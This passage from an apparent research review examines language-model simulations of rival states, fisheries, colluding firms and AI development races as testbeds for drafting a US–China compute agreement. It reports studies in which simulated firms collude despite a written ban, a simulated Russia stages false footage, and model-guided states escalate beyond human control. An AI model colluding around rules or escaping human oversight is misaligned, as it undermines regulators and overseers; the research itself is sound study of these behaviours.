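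If the simulated government withdraws in all eight versions, the drafters have good reason to re-examine the inspection clause. If it withdraws only when told to overtake its rival, the value of the result depends on whether the real government has that goal, which the simulation can't show. If the free responses repeatedly include an option that wasn't on the menu, such as a private explanation before the findings become public, the drafters may have found a clause to add to the agreement.

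## Whether a simulated rival resembles a real one

A simulated government can give the same answer in every version of a test and still behave unlike the government it represents. How much that matters depends on what the planner wants from the simulation. The strictest standard is *prediction*, which requires the simulated rival to do what the real one later does. *Matching* requires only that, over many runs, the model chooses each action about as often as people playing the same position do. *Discovery* requires the model to produce a plausible move that the planner had not considered.

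A simulation can meet one of these standards and fail another. Suppose inspectors under the invented US–China agreement find unregistered chips in China, and ten teams of China specialists play Beijing's response. Five teams admit the violation and five deny it. A model that admits it in half its runs exactly matches the split between the teams, but it would predict any one team's choice only half the time, and the real government will respond only once.

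Suppose that in one run out of thirty, the simulated government sells the chips on paper to a company in a third country, leaves them where they are, and claims that they no longer belong in its registry. Beijing may never do this, so the run may be worthless as a prediction. None of the ten teams thought of the move, so the run doesn't match their play either. But the drafters can see that the second article doesn't mention foreign-owned chips and add a phrase that covers every chip on a country's territory.

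A simulated rival used to discover possible moves must still resemble the real one to some degree, since a move that the real rival has no means of making wastes the drafters' time. Predicting the rival's moves requires a much closer resemblance. When the simulation is used for discovery, the drafters can check each proposed move one fact at a time.

### 214 experts in a Taiwan Strait crisis

In the best-known test of matching, *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues recruited 214 people with backgrounds in the military, intelligence, government or academia and put them into 48 teams. Each team advised the US president during a fictional crisis in 2026, in which many small Chinese militia vessels confronted an American carrier group near the Taiwan Strait. The president's priorities, in order, were to protect American service members, limit damage to the carrier group and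 avoid escalation.

In the first move, the teams recommended when to open fire and how to use a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, they learned that the president had used the weapon and that a misfire had caused Chinese casualties. They then chose how to respond to a China that wanted either to escalate or to preserve the status quo. Across the two moves, the teams could choose from 21 actions.

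The researchers gave the same material to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In each game, a single model wrote the discussion among a team of six people and then the team's decisions. The researchers ran 80 games for each set-up. The humans and models never played against each other.

GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions at rates that were not significantly different from those of the human teams, compared with 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. This test is generous because, with 48 human teams and 80 simulated games, a model's rate could differ by about 18 percentage points on an action that people chose half the time and still count as a match. The counts are also unstable. In an earlier version of the study, with 107 experts in 21 teams, Lamparth and colleagues found matches on 13 actions for GPT-3.5 and 8 for GPT-4.

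Some of the differences would have mattered in a real crisis. In the first move, all three models were more inclined than the humans to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o also used the AI weapon for targeting more than the humans did. Among human teams that began with restraint, 65 per cent turned aggressive in the second move, compared with 73 per cent for GPT-4 and 86 per cent for GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire at Chinese vessels when the briefing included the president's priorities, even though one of those priorities was to avoid escalation.

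The simulated advisers also didn't argue like real ones. They made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the prompt emphasised that they had to discuss the options. Lamparth and colleagues call this a "farcical harmony". They described every member of a team as a strict pacifist in one run and as an aggressive sociopath in another, but neither description significantly changed any model's choices.

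Both the people and the models played the American side, so the study tests whether a model can stand in for a panel of mostly American-minded experts, not whether it can play the Chinese government. The models are several generations old, and the researchers expected more capable ones to produce better discussions.

### Student groups and six newer models

In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) had models play China and many other actors. They used four simulations that American universities had run with graduate students, on the Middle East, the Arctic, a US wildfire, and tensions between the United States, China and Taiwan. Each group of students represented one country or organisation and, in each round, chose one economic, one security and one political action from menus of three to six options. The comparison between the models' and students' choices covers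 63 decisions in the first round, three from each of 21 groups, and 45 in the second.

Six models received the same background material and menus. The table gives the share of decisions on which each model chose exactly what the students chose.

| Model | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 54.0% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.3% | 26.2% |
| Mistral 3 | 47.6% | 15.6% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 46.0% | 33.3% |
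| Qwen 3.5-Plus | 31.7% | 26.7% |
| Grok 4.1 | 25.4% | 22.5% |

Picking at random from three to six options would match the students' choices 17 to 33 per cent of the time. Four of the models clearly beat that rate in the first round, but none did in the second.

Solopova and colleagues suggest that models and people update their strategies differently as a crisis grows more complicated, but two features of the study's design could explain the results more simply. First, the students announced and discussed their first-round results before choosing again, whereas each model had to decide for all the actors and both rounds in a single reply, so it never saw what the students were reacting to. Second, the wildfire simulation, where models and students agreed most, had only one round, so it raised only the first-round scores.

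Even the first-round figures are hard to interpret, because only one group played each actor. Gemini's 54 per cent agreement with the students is as good as anyone could expect if a second group of students would have agreed with the first on 50 per cent of decisions, but poor if the second group would have agreed on 80 per cent. The students were also novices, learning about these countries from a short presentation and a briefing paper, so even perfect agreement would show only that a model can match novices' decisions.

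The researchers also used GPT-4o to classify the reasoning in the models' explanations. They conclude that all six models reasoned cooperatively, stressed stability and coordination, and seldom made openly adversarial arguments. That would be a weakness in a simulated rival, but the classification leaves room for doubt because its most common category, at 34 to 38 per cent of main arguments, covers deterrence and the balance of power as well as de-escalation. The models' actions were harsher than their language, since every model chose significantly more severe actions in the second round than in the first.

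### Fifteen attachés against a simulated Russia

*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a November 2025 exercise in which George Mason University's National Security Institute had a language model play Russia against 15 defence attachés and senior military representatives from 12 NATO countries. The institute calls the model ChatGPT 4.0, which was already old at the time. In the scenario, a Russian drilling platform under naval escort anchors in Norway's exclusive economic zone near Svalbard, and the allies have to decide whether it is a commercial venture or a military encroachment.

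The institute simulated Russia with a prompt that listed strategic priorities and gave weights to the institutions that influence Russian policy, with the most weight on Putin's regime. A penalty for escalation averaged the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and instability at home. The institutions' weights could change during play. For example, the defence ministry's weight rose by 0.1 if NATO used force.

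Each turn, the model had to return one national decision, with two or three sentences of rationale and a one-line position from each institution. A gamemaster checked for obvious errors but did not rewrite anything. The attachés had thirty minutes to choose a response by majority.

When Norway tried to board the platform, the simulated Russia sent armed coast guard vessels to block the approach, protested to the UN Security Council and banned exports of Arctic crude oil. It also released staged footage that portrayed the boarding as aggression, and began deniable underwater operations. The attachés split between those who wanted to keep up the pressure and those who feared losing the public argument.

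The attachés and four outside specialists on Russia judged the play afterwards. They recognised the mixture of legal claims, economic pressure and deniable action from real Russian conduct, and found that the model used it consistently from turn to turn.

Their main complaint was that the simulated Russia was too reasonable. It never made a nuclear threat, never used direct contact between leaders, and never reacted out of proportion. One specialist described Russia's usual approach as a repeated game of chicken, which was largely missing here. Some participants also felt that the pressure rose in steady steps whatever NATO did. The simulated state also worked too smoothly, without the supply problems, corruption and false reports to superiors that hamper the real one.

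Wolfe attributes much of this to the prompt. It rewarded caution through the escalation penalty, contained no profile of Putin's temperament, and left out the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. It also gave the model no definite goal, and at one point the simulated Russia proposed a UN conference on the Arctic environment that served no apparent purpose. Because the prompt did not include a question about which alternatives the model had rejected, the model's rationales mostly described what a move would achieve.

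The model also made factual errors, which affect discovery differently. It offered Poland better terms on liquefied natural gas, which Russia does not export to Poland, so that move was useless. It also based a "Scientific Safety Zone" around the platform on a 1974 convention on safety at sea, until the Latvian attaché pointed out that the convention provides for no such zones. But a real government might make a baseless legal claim, and the attachés' debate over how to answer one was among the exercise's more useful results.

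The exercise tested whether the moves looked plausible, which is weaker evidence than matching or prediction. Wolfe concludes that the model created the kind of dilemmas a human team would have, but the exercise could not establish that, because the model played a single game and no human team played the same Russia. The exercise came closest to testing discovery, but it did not record which moves the attachés had expected. A drafting team that repeats the format could fix this by writing down, before play begins, every response it expects from the rival.

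### Is a game without people a wargame?

Panda and Reddie (2026) argue that games played only by models should not be treated as wargames, though they accept that researchers can learn about the models from them. Their War on the Rocks article, *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, was prompted by Payne's nuclear games. Panda studies nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Reddie directs a security research centre at the University of California, Berkeley.

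They argue that a wargame exists to draw out human judgment under uncertainty and pressure. Players bring professional habits, institutional knowledge and attitudes to risk that they might never mention in an interview. A game's value lies in how and why they decide as well as what they decide, so the discussion afterwards matters a great deal. A model has none of this background, and its choices are data about the model. Calling its games wargames is therefore a category error, because it treats the study of human decisions as a search for the best move.

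Many wargames study human judgment, but planners also use them for other purposes. Panda and Reddie themselves include exploratory games, which examine a new problem. These games show how players think, but they also produce options, which are equally useful whoever thought of them. For example, the finding that the invented registry overlooks foreign-owned chips depends on the wording of the second article, not on anyone's psychology.

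Human players are also an imperfect source of data on how a real rival would behave. When American experts play Beijing, the game produces data about those experts, whose picture of Chinese decision-making may be as mistaken as a model's and comes from some of the same books. But human players share some traits with real leaders that a model lacks, such as fatigue and the fear of looking weak in front of colleagues. They can also explain their choices afterwards, whereas a model's explanation may not reflect how it made its choice.

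Experiments can settle whether a model's choices carry any information about people. The models in the Taiwan Strait game matched the experts on roughly half the actions, so their choices do carry some. But nobody could have said in advance which actions would match, and a planner simulating a new situation has no human results to compare with. Panda and Reddie's warning therefore holds up well on prediction and matching.

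Their objection to using models for discovery is much milder than the phrase "category error" suggests. They recommend models as assistants that help human players think through an adversary's likely responses, and as tools for writing scenarios and analysing transcripts. They accept a drafter using a model to propose ways to evade the agreement, with people judging the proposals.

Another reply is that the games are indeed about models, and that governments may come to act on models' advice. The US Army has experimented with generative AI in planning events and command exercises for several years, according to *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026). Mazarr's chapter *AI as Strategist* (2026) takes the idea much further, offering hypotheses about strategy in a future where models guide most states and mainly play against other models.

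To explore that future, Mazarr had Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini respond to one another's moves in various scenarios and then discuss the lessons. The trials suggested that such states would trade dozens of moves a day, probing for advantage, and that even models aware of the danger could escalate towards conflict. Human leaders might lose control of the process. Mazarr calls this evidence anecdotal and doubts that leaders would ever hand over strategy completely.

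If he is right about the pace, some rules would need rethinking. Thirty days' notice of an inspection gives a human bureaucracy a few weeks to react, but model-guided states could make hundreds of moves in that time. But simulating such a state would inform a drafter only if the drafter's model behaved like the state's. A foreign ministry would give its system classified files and instructions that no outsider has, and officials would still choose among the system's suggestions. Models also behave very differently in the same situation, as the crisis games showed, so the ministry's choice of model would matter a great deal.

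### What distorts a simulated leader

A model playing a foreign leader draws on published text, much of it in English. Panda and Reddie suggest that models plausibly escalate in simulations because this text covers coercion far more fully than de-escalation. They add that strategists have written little about how to tolerate a defeat, and that governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. They did not measure these effects.

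The results described here only partly fit that explanation. The simulated Russia in the Arctic was too cautious, and the six models in the student simulations mostly used cooperative language. Models may have learned threats from writing about nuclear crises and diplomatic courtesy from writing about almost everything else. If so, the framing of a scenario would determine whether a drafter gets threats or courtesy, and a plan about AI could draw either.

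The evidence that language matters is more direct. Solopova and colleagues cite research by Guey and others on 11 models, which found geopolitical biases that varied across languages in how the models framed US–China tensions. In the nuclear tests described in the previous section, some models also chose differently in Japanese than in English. It is unclear whether using a model from the rival's own country would help. The Chinese model Qwen agreed with the American students less than most models did, but so did the American model Grok, and no one has checked whether Qwen plays China more accurately.

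Earlier research has found models falling back on stereotypes when they play personas. The attachés and specialists in the Arctic exercise complained of nearly the opposite problem, that the simulated Russia could have been any sensible state. The models that played pacifists and sociopaths the same way also ignored their assigned characters. Newer models do respond to a country's name, as the nuclear benchmark showed. A drafter can look for both faults by running the same scenario with the country's real name, an invented name, and another country's name. If the answers are the same each time, the model is playing a generic state.

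Making a bland simulated rival more realistic can reintroduce the stereotype. Wolfe recommends adding a leader's personal triggers, sensitivity to humiliation and taste for brinkmanship to the prompt. This would probably make the simulated Russia more convincing to the specialists, but partly because it would repeat their own beliefs. If they are wrong about the Kremlin, the simulation will be wrong in the same way, and its agreement with them will look like confirmation.

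Some of what a rival knows and wants never reaches a model. Panda and Reddie point out that officials discuss the limits of their own threats behind closed doors, and that these discussions probably don't enter the training text. The effect of this missing information is hard to measure because outside researchers don't have it either. The frictionless state in the Arctic exercise may be one result, since governments seldom publish accounts of their own confusion. But the error about gas exports to Poland concerned a public fact, so secrecy doesn't explain all of the model's errors.

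Safety training could also limit the moves a simulated rival makes. A model might refuse to plan an assassination or a massacre, or might choose something milder without saying so, and the drafter would not learn that the option existed. The evidence for this is weak. Payne suspected that such training had restrained GPT-5.2 in games without a deadline, but could not prove it. In the Arctic exercise, the model readily staged false footage and mapped weak points in undersea cables, so its training did not block deception or covert action. It made no nuclear threats. Wolfe attributes this to the escalation penalty and to training text that favours measured answers, but the exercise could not separate the effect of either from that of safety training.

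The drafter can start by running the same scenario without the penalty. If the threats then appear, the prompt had suppressed them. If they don't, the drafter can add a threat to the menu and ask the model how the rival would carry it out. If the model refuses, people will have to supply that part of the rival's behaviour themselves.

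## Simulated commons, markets and negotiations as policy testbeds

A policy testbed changes one rule and holds everything else fixed. Flaws in the simulated actors matter less when a drafter only wants to compare two rules, because the same flawed actors face both. If simulated firms are too timid under both rules, the difference between the outcomes may still be informative. That difference is misleading when the flaw affects one rule more than the other, for example if the timid firms obey a warning that real firms would ignore.

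### Actors made of equations and actors made of text

Researchers built testbeds long before language models existed. In a traditional agent-based model, each actor follows equations that the modeller has written. Suppose that the invented US–China agreement fined firms for exceeding the cap on training runs. A simulated firm might break the cap whenever

G > pF

where G is its gain from a secret run, p is the probability of detection and F is the fine. With a gain of $100 million and a fine of $400 million, the firm cheats if p is 20 per cent and complies if p is 30 per cent. The modeller knows exactly why it changed its behaviour, but the firm can never do anything that the equation leaves out.

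A language model in the same position reads the rule itself. It can exploit a vague phrase, offer another firm a deal or stop registering chips, even if the modeller never thought of these responses. But the modeller has less control, because no number in the simulation represents the firm's fear of a fine and so that fear cannot be held constant. Changing the rule also changes the prompt, and models react to wording as well as substance. Researchers can check for this by writing each rule in several ways. If the results differ as much between two wordings of one rule as between two different rules, the comparison is weak evidence about the rules' effects.

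### A month in the GovSim fishery

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, introduced a testbed called GovSim, short for Governance of the Commons Simulation. In its best-known scenario, five copies of a model fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month has four steps:

1. Each agent privately chooses how many tons to catch.
2. The program carries out all the catches at once and reveals who took what.
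3. The agents discuss the situation freely.
4. The remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the stock collapses for good.

The group can take 50 tons a month from a full lake indefinitely, which is 10 tons per agent. If each agent takes 12 tons instead, 40 tons remain and grow to 80. The same catch in the second month leaves 20 tons, which grow to 40. In the third month the agents try to take 60 tons from a lake that holds 40, which empties it.

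Piatti and colleagues also built versions with a shared pasture and a polluted river, using the same arithmetic. They ran each model 15 times across the three scenarios. The resource lasted 12 months in 53.3 per cent of runs with GPT-4o, 46.7 with Claude 3 Opus, 40.0 with GPT-4-turbo, 20.0 with Qwen-110B and 6.7 with GPT-4. It never lasted that long with the other eight models in the main results, most of which exhausted it within about a month.

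The communication experiment comes closest to a policy test. Piatti and colleagues took the four models that had survived in more than 10 per cent of runs, removed the discussion step and changed nothing else. Overuse of the resource rose by 22 per cent. With discussion, the agents usually agreed on catches at or below the sustainable level.

Average survival also rose by four months when each agent's memory included a sentence warning that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. Piatti and colleagues based the sentence on the moral question "What if everybody does that?" But it also gave the agents the sustainable amount, and models that were better at calculating this amount tended to survive longer anyway. The improvement may therefore have come more from having this number than from moral reasoning, which is one reason to check that agents understand a game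 before drawing conclusions about its rules.

Cooperation was also vulnerable to outsiders. When a newcomer that was told to care only about its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, the survival rate fell from 53.3 to 33.3 per cent. This drop, from 8 of 15 runs to 5, could easily be chance. In one successful run, the newcomer took a large catch at first, then cut back after discussions with the others.

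Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse*", repeated part of the original work and added models such as DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini. Large models could sustain the fishery with or without the extra sentence, while smaller ones failed without it. These results look better than the original ones, but the study ran only the fishery, where models had already done best, and repeated each of the original set-ups three times. It also put DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini in the same lake and found that a stronger model could lead a weaker one to behave more sustainably. Results from a testbed in which one model plays everyone may therefore be wrong for a mixed group. Neither study included a model released after 2024, so their survival rates are a poor guide to what models in use in late 2026 would do.

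### A written ban and an enforced one

Anyone drafting an agreement has to decide how much to spend on enforcement. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested whether a written prohibition is enough to stop simulated firms from colluding. They used a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price of each product falls as total output rises:

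P = α − Q/β

Here P is the price, Q is total output, and α and β describe demand. The study builds on a 2024 experiment with α = 100 and β = 2, in which two firms sell the same two products. One firm can make the first product for $40 a unit and the second for $50, and the other firm's costs are the reverse. If the firms compete independently, both prices settle at about $63 and each firm earns about $1,444 a round. If each makes only its cheaper product, prices rise to $70 and each earns $1,800. The firms can reach this division without exchanging a message, by reacting to each other's output.

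Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three arrangements. In the first, the firms were told only to maximise long-run profit. In the second, each prompt also included a notice that banned collusion, market division and restricting output, and warned that decisions might be monitored, but firms that ignored it faced no penalty. In the third, a program monitored the market for signs of collusion and issued warnings, then fines of 35 to 100 per cent of a round's profit, and finally suspensions. Firms could recover their standing by behaving competitively, and were told their own status and their rival's every round.

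GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash each played against a copy of itself and against the other two, with 90 runs per arrangement. The researchers scored collusion from 0 to 4, based on how far the firms' specialisation and each market's concentration exceeded the levels expected if the firms competed independently.

| Outcome | No rule | Written ban | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
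| Runs with severe collusion (score 4) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The written ban made little difference on average, but its effect differed between models. The collusion score fell from 3.20 to 2.40 between two Grok firms and rose from 2.93 to 3.60 between two GPT-5 Mini firms. Enforcement lowered the score for all six pairings.

The enforcement scheme follows the same logic as the equation-driven firm, which is that the expected sanction should at least equal the gain from colluding. In the example above, dividing the market earns each firm an extra $356 a round, so a sanction that follows half the time has to cost at least $711. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines, so the simulated firms did not simply calculate this and comply.

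Several features of the design favoured enforcement. The program penalised specialisation and concentration, which the collusion score also measures, so firms could improve their score by avoiding the penalised patterns. Profits fell by 16 per cent, which suggests a real change in the market, but the fines account for part of the fall. The researchers chose the penalties through pilot runs, whereas the ban was a single fixed text. The notices also advised firms to "diversify across commodities". A fourth arrangement with the same notices but no fines would have shown how much of the effect came from this advice.

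Detection was also much easier than it would be under a treaty, because the program had access to every firm's output in every round, while inspectors under the invented agreement would see only registered data centres. The result is a good reason to test a prohibition without enforcement before relying on it, but it is weak evidence of how well inspections would work when the parties can hide their activity.

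### When a role outweighs the payoffs

A testbed can only compare fines or inspections if the actors respond to them. In *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026) found that giving actors a role can make them much less responsive. They built 53 environmental policy scenarios in which an industrialist decides whether to pollute, a government whether to regulate, an activist whether to campaign, and a citizen whether to buy cheap or green products. In 12 scenarios, the payoffs made the most polluting combination a Nash equilibrium, meaning no actor could do better by changing only its own choice. In one of these, polluting earned the industrialist at least 9.5 points whatever the others did, and clean production earned at most 3.

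The researchers varied whether the actors had personas and whether they could see the payoffs. For the runs with visible payoffs, the table shows how often all four made the choices that led to the polluting equilibrium in those 12 scenarios.

| Model | With personas | Without personas |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 0% |

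The personas were not especially pro-environment, and the industrialist persona preferred profitability and flexibility. Yet in one run with hidden payoffs, Qwen2.5-7B wrote that polluting paid better in the short term but still chose clean production, citing corporate responsibility.

The zeros exaggerate the effect on individual actors, because one deviation out of four is enough to miss the equilibrium. If each actor independently made the payoff-maximising choice 70 per cent of the time, all four would do so only 24 per cent of the time. Across the models, actors with personas chose the green action in 20 to 59 per cent of cases. Removing the personas also changed the instructions, since actors without one were told to choose based on payoffs. Even then, they did not reliably reach an equilibrium. In the 41 scenarios where the green combination was an equilibrium, Qwen2.5-32B without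 personas reached an equilibrium in only 16.6 per cent of runs when payoffs were visible, compared with 96.1 per cent when they were hidden. All four models are small, so larger ones may balance roles and payoffs differently.

A modeller who gives a government a national character faces the same problem, although Manoranjan and Gaikwad did not test this. For example, the prompt for one government in the compute agreement might describe a proud country that distrusts foreign inspectors. The model may then refuse inspections whether the penalty is trivial or ruinous, and the drafter might conclude that penalties don't work, when the description in the prompt caused the refusals.

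Real governments sometimes put pride ahead of material interests, so a model that does this isn't necessarily wrong. The drafter needs to know whether the behaviour comes from evidence about the country or from the modeller's choice of words. One check is to make cheating extremely profitable in some runs and disastrous in others. If the simulated government's choice never changes, its description has determined the outcome. A second check is to reword the description, because seven versions of the personas in the environmental games produced more than two different outcomes per scenario on average, and up to five in some.

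### A regulator that changes the rules after each release

Even a sound comparison can go out of date when new models appear. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) studied this in *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets*, using records of 80,100 games of bargaining, trade and persuasion between 13 older models. Two people, Alice and Bob, each choose a model to act for them. A regulator chooses the rules, such as whether the models may exchange messages and how many rounds they have. The regulator is a calculation, not a language model. It works out which models Alice and Bob would choose under each set of rules, then selects the rules with the fairest or most efficient result.

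In one bargaining example, the regulator wants fairness, on a scale where 1 is best:

1. With four models available, the best rules score 1.00. Alice earns 0.49 and Bob 0.50.
2. Alice releases a fifth model. Under the existing rules she would use it, and fairness would fall to 0.976.
3. The regulator switches to rules that score 0.990, under which neither side uses the new model.
4. Alice now earns 0.52 and Bob 0.46.

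Alice gains from the release of a model that nobody uses, because the regulator changes the rules once the model is available. Shapira and colleagues call this the "Poisoned Apple" effect. It accounted for up to about three in ten of the cases in which a release helped one side and hurt the other. Letting the regulator ban one model made the effect more common. In bargaining games with a fairness goal, its share rose from 25.0 to 40.6 per cent, because a release could now change which model the regulator banned as well as which rules it chose.

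After 43 to 53 per cent of releases, the regulator's existing rules were no longer the best available. This probably overstates how often a real regulator would need to act, since the simulated one changes the rules for any improvement, however small (0.014 in the example), and knows the outcome under every alternative. Shapira and colleagues do not claim that the effect has occurred in a real market, but their study gives drafters a reason to rerun a testbed when new models are released and to consider how a rule might change in response to a capability that no one has used yet.

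### Three claims a testbed might support

The most modest claim is that a rule can fail in a particular way. As with a move discovered by a simulated rival, one run is enough to support this claim if an expert confirms that a real actor could do the same. Someone also has to check the log to make sure the simulated actor did not exploit a programming error.

A stronger claim is that rule A works better than rule B among these agents. The study of collusion makes this kind of claim when it compares enforcement with a written ban. Such a claim requires repeated runs, several models, several wordings of each rule, equal effort in tuning both rules, and a measure of success that neither rule directly targets. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) add that researchers should make features such as autonomy and governance adjustable, for example by varying the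 range of permitted actions or the frequency of audits. They also warn that agents may flood a communication channel or evade the penalties, in which case the experiment no longer tests the intended rule.

This second claim is enough for some purposes. Lee and colleagues argue that societies of AI agents deserve study in their own right, not merely as simulations of human society. If companies use such agents to set output or negotiate prices, a regulator needs to know how the agents themselves respond to a rule. Even for this purpose, Lee and colleagues consider two-agent markets too small and restricted to show what would happen in a large population.

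A treaty governs people and states, so its drafters need support for the hardest claim, that rule A would also work better than rule B among them. Researchers have to compare the testbed with human behaviour under both rules, because a testbed that matches people perfectly under one rule can still fail to predict what they would do under another. The violation rates need not match. If a shorter notice period cuts violations from 30 to 15 per cent among models and from 10 to 5 per cent among people, the testbed ranks the two rules correctly even though its rates are too high.

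Researchers could start with rule changes that are easy to test on volunteers, such as allowing discussion in a shared fishery. New experiments are better than famous ones, whose results may be in the models' training data. For the compute agreement, compliance officers from technology companies could play the firms under a thirty-day and a two-day notice period, and the drafters could see whether the models' behaviour shifts in the same direction as the officers'. If it does, the drafters would have some reason to trust the testbed's result for a ten-day period. They would have much less reason to trust its simulated governments, because no one can run the same treaty twice with real states and change only the notice period.

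## Simulating AI races, regulation and treaties

A few researchers have built testbeds for AI governance. Most are small games in which each player has two choices. The best documented is a race between two AI companies, because both language models and about 340 people have played it.

### A race at two speeds

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people up and had each run a company. In every round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. Safe moves a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Each round also pays points:

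| Own choice | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, it ends with a probability of 20 per cent, which makes the average length nine rounds. The company that is ahead at the end wins 100 points, and companies that are level split them. But a company that wins or ties may suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned, with probability

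q = p × (Unsafe rounds / total rounds)

The researchers set the maximum risk, p, at 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9. A losing company never suffers a setback and keeps the points from its rounds.

Suppose a race lasts nine rounds. A company that always chooses Unsafe against a rival that always chooses Safe earns 9 × 2.4 = 21.6 points plus the prize, for a total of 121.6. It keeps these points with probability 1 − p, so at a maximum risk of 0.1 its expected score is about 109. The table gives the expected score for each combination.

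| Company | Rival | Risk 0.1 | Risk 0.6 | Risk 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 59.0 | 59.0 | 59.0 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| Always Safe | Always Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

If its rival races, a company does better by racing too at all three risk levels, though only slightly at 0.9. If its rival stays safe, racing is better only at a risk level of 0.1. At the two higher levels, both companies would do far better if both stayed safe than if both raced, but each has a reason to race if it expects the other to.

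Racing for a single round can earn even more points. Against a rival that always chooses Safe, a company that chooses Unsafe once in nine rounds finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize. Even at a maximum risk of 0.9, its chance of a setback is only 10 per cent, so it can expect about 99 points instead of 59. A player that never responds to violations is therefore easy to exploit, which is one reason for a treaty to include responses to small violations as well as large ones.

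Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was higher, but found no significant difference between maximum risks of 0.6 and 0.9. People's attitudes to risk, measured in a separate gambling task, did not predict their choices either. In unplanned analyses, players were more likely to choose Unsafe just after their rival did. The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker, since the effect of race position was barely significant in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113).

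### Can the model follow the race?

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same race. Before interpreting any choices, they tested how well one small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, understood the game. They asked it 41 questions, some in several wordings, and collected 685 answers.

| Type of question | Correct |
|---|---|
| Points for one round | 100.0% |
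| Recalling a rule | 97.4% |
| Scoring the end of the race | 53.3% |
| Working out the current position from past moves | 37.0% |
| Updating the position after new moves | 22.2% |
| Calculating an expected payoff | 16.7% |

The model could state the rules but often failed to apply them over several rounds. Overall accuracy was 52.1 per cent without help and 75.6 per cent when the question included the result of the arithmetic. During a race, a program keeps the score and gives the model the current position, so poor tracking matters less than the table suggests. But the model still has to work out which choice will give the better result over the whole race, and it got only one in six of those calculations right.

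Pham and colleagues also changed how they presented the game without changing its rules. Rewording 41 questions changed the model's answer to 12 of them, but only 3 of those changes made a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right. When they added a card listing the immediate consequences of each choice, the rate of Unsafe play rose from 52.0 to 60.8 per cent, but the difference could be due to chance.

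Pham and colleagues also replaced the labels "Safe" and "Unsafe" with the neutral letters P and Q and presented the game through different stories. When P meant Safe, the story changed how the model played in six comparisons, by up to 34 percentage points. When Q meant Safe, the story made no difference. They treat this result with caution because the design did not fully separate the choice of letter from other differences between runs, and the model had failed the comprehension test for this version. Even so, anyone testing a treaty can copy the method by replacing a loaded word such as "cheat" with a letter, then swapping which letter stands for which action.

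The audit covered only Qwen, a model from 2024, so it does not show how well the seven newer models in the main comparison understood the race.

### Seven models and 340 people

Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. Each of the seven models played against a copy of itself. The rate of Unsafe choices was 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5, 54 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano, and from 73 to 83 per cent for the three Gemini Flash models.

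GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, but its choices followed a different pattern. The rival's previous move was by far the best predictor of a person's next choice but helped little in predicting GPT-5.4-nano's. Claude Sonnet 5 resembled people in this respect, but it raced less than half as often.

Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe at nearly every turn when the risk was lowest and almost never when it was highest. According to the payoff table, that is the best strategy for two companies that always make the same choice as each other, since at a risk of 0.1 each earns 61.2 points if both choose Unsafe and 59 if both stay safe. A model playing its own copy is in that position, unlike a real company or government.

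Pham and colleagues then used a program to group similar histories of the first five rounds. It found 11 patterns, and people used all of them. Claude Opus 5's histories all fell into two patterns, and 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's fell into three. Models were bound to look narrow in this comparison, because 60 histories from one model are more like one person playing 60 times than like 60 people. But drafters often build simulations with one model in every role, and such simulations would miss much of the variety that real players bring.

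The maximum risk works somewhat like a penalty for unsafe development, so varying it is a simple policy test. The table shows how often five of the models chose Unsafe at each level of maximum risk.

| Model | Risk 0.1 | Risk 0.6 | Risk 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100.0% | 80.1% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 72.3% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% |
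| GPT-5.4-nano | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% |

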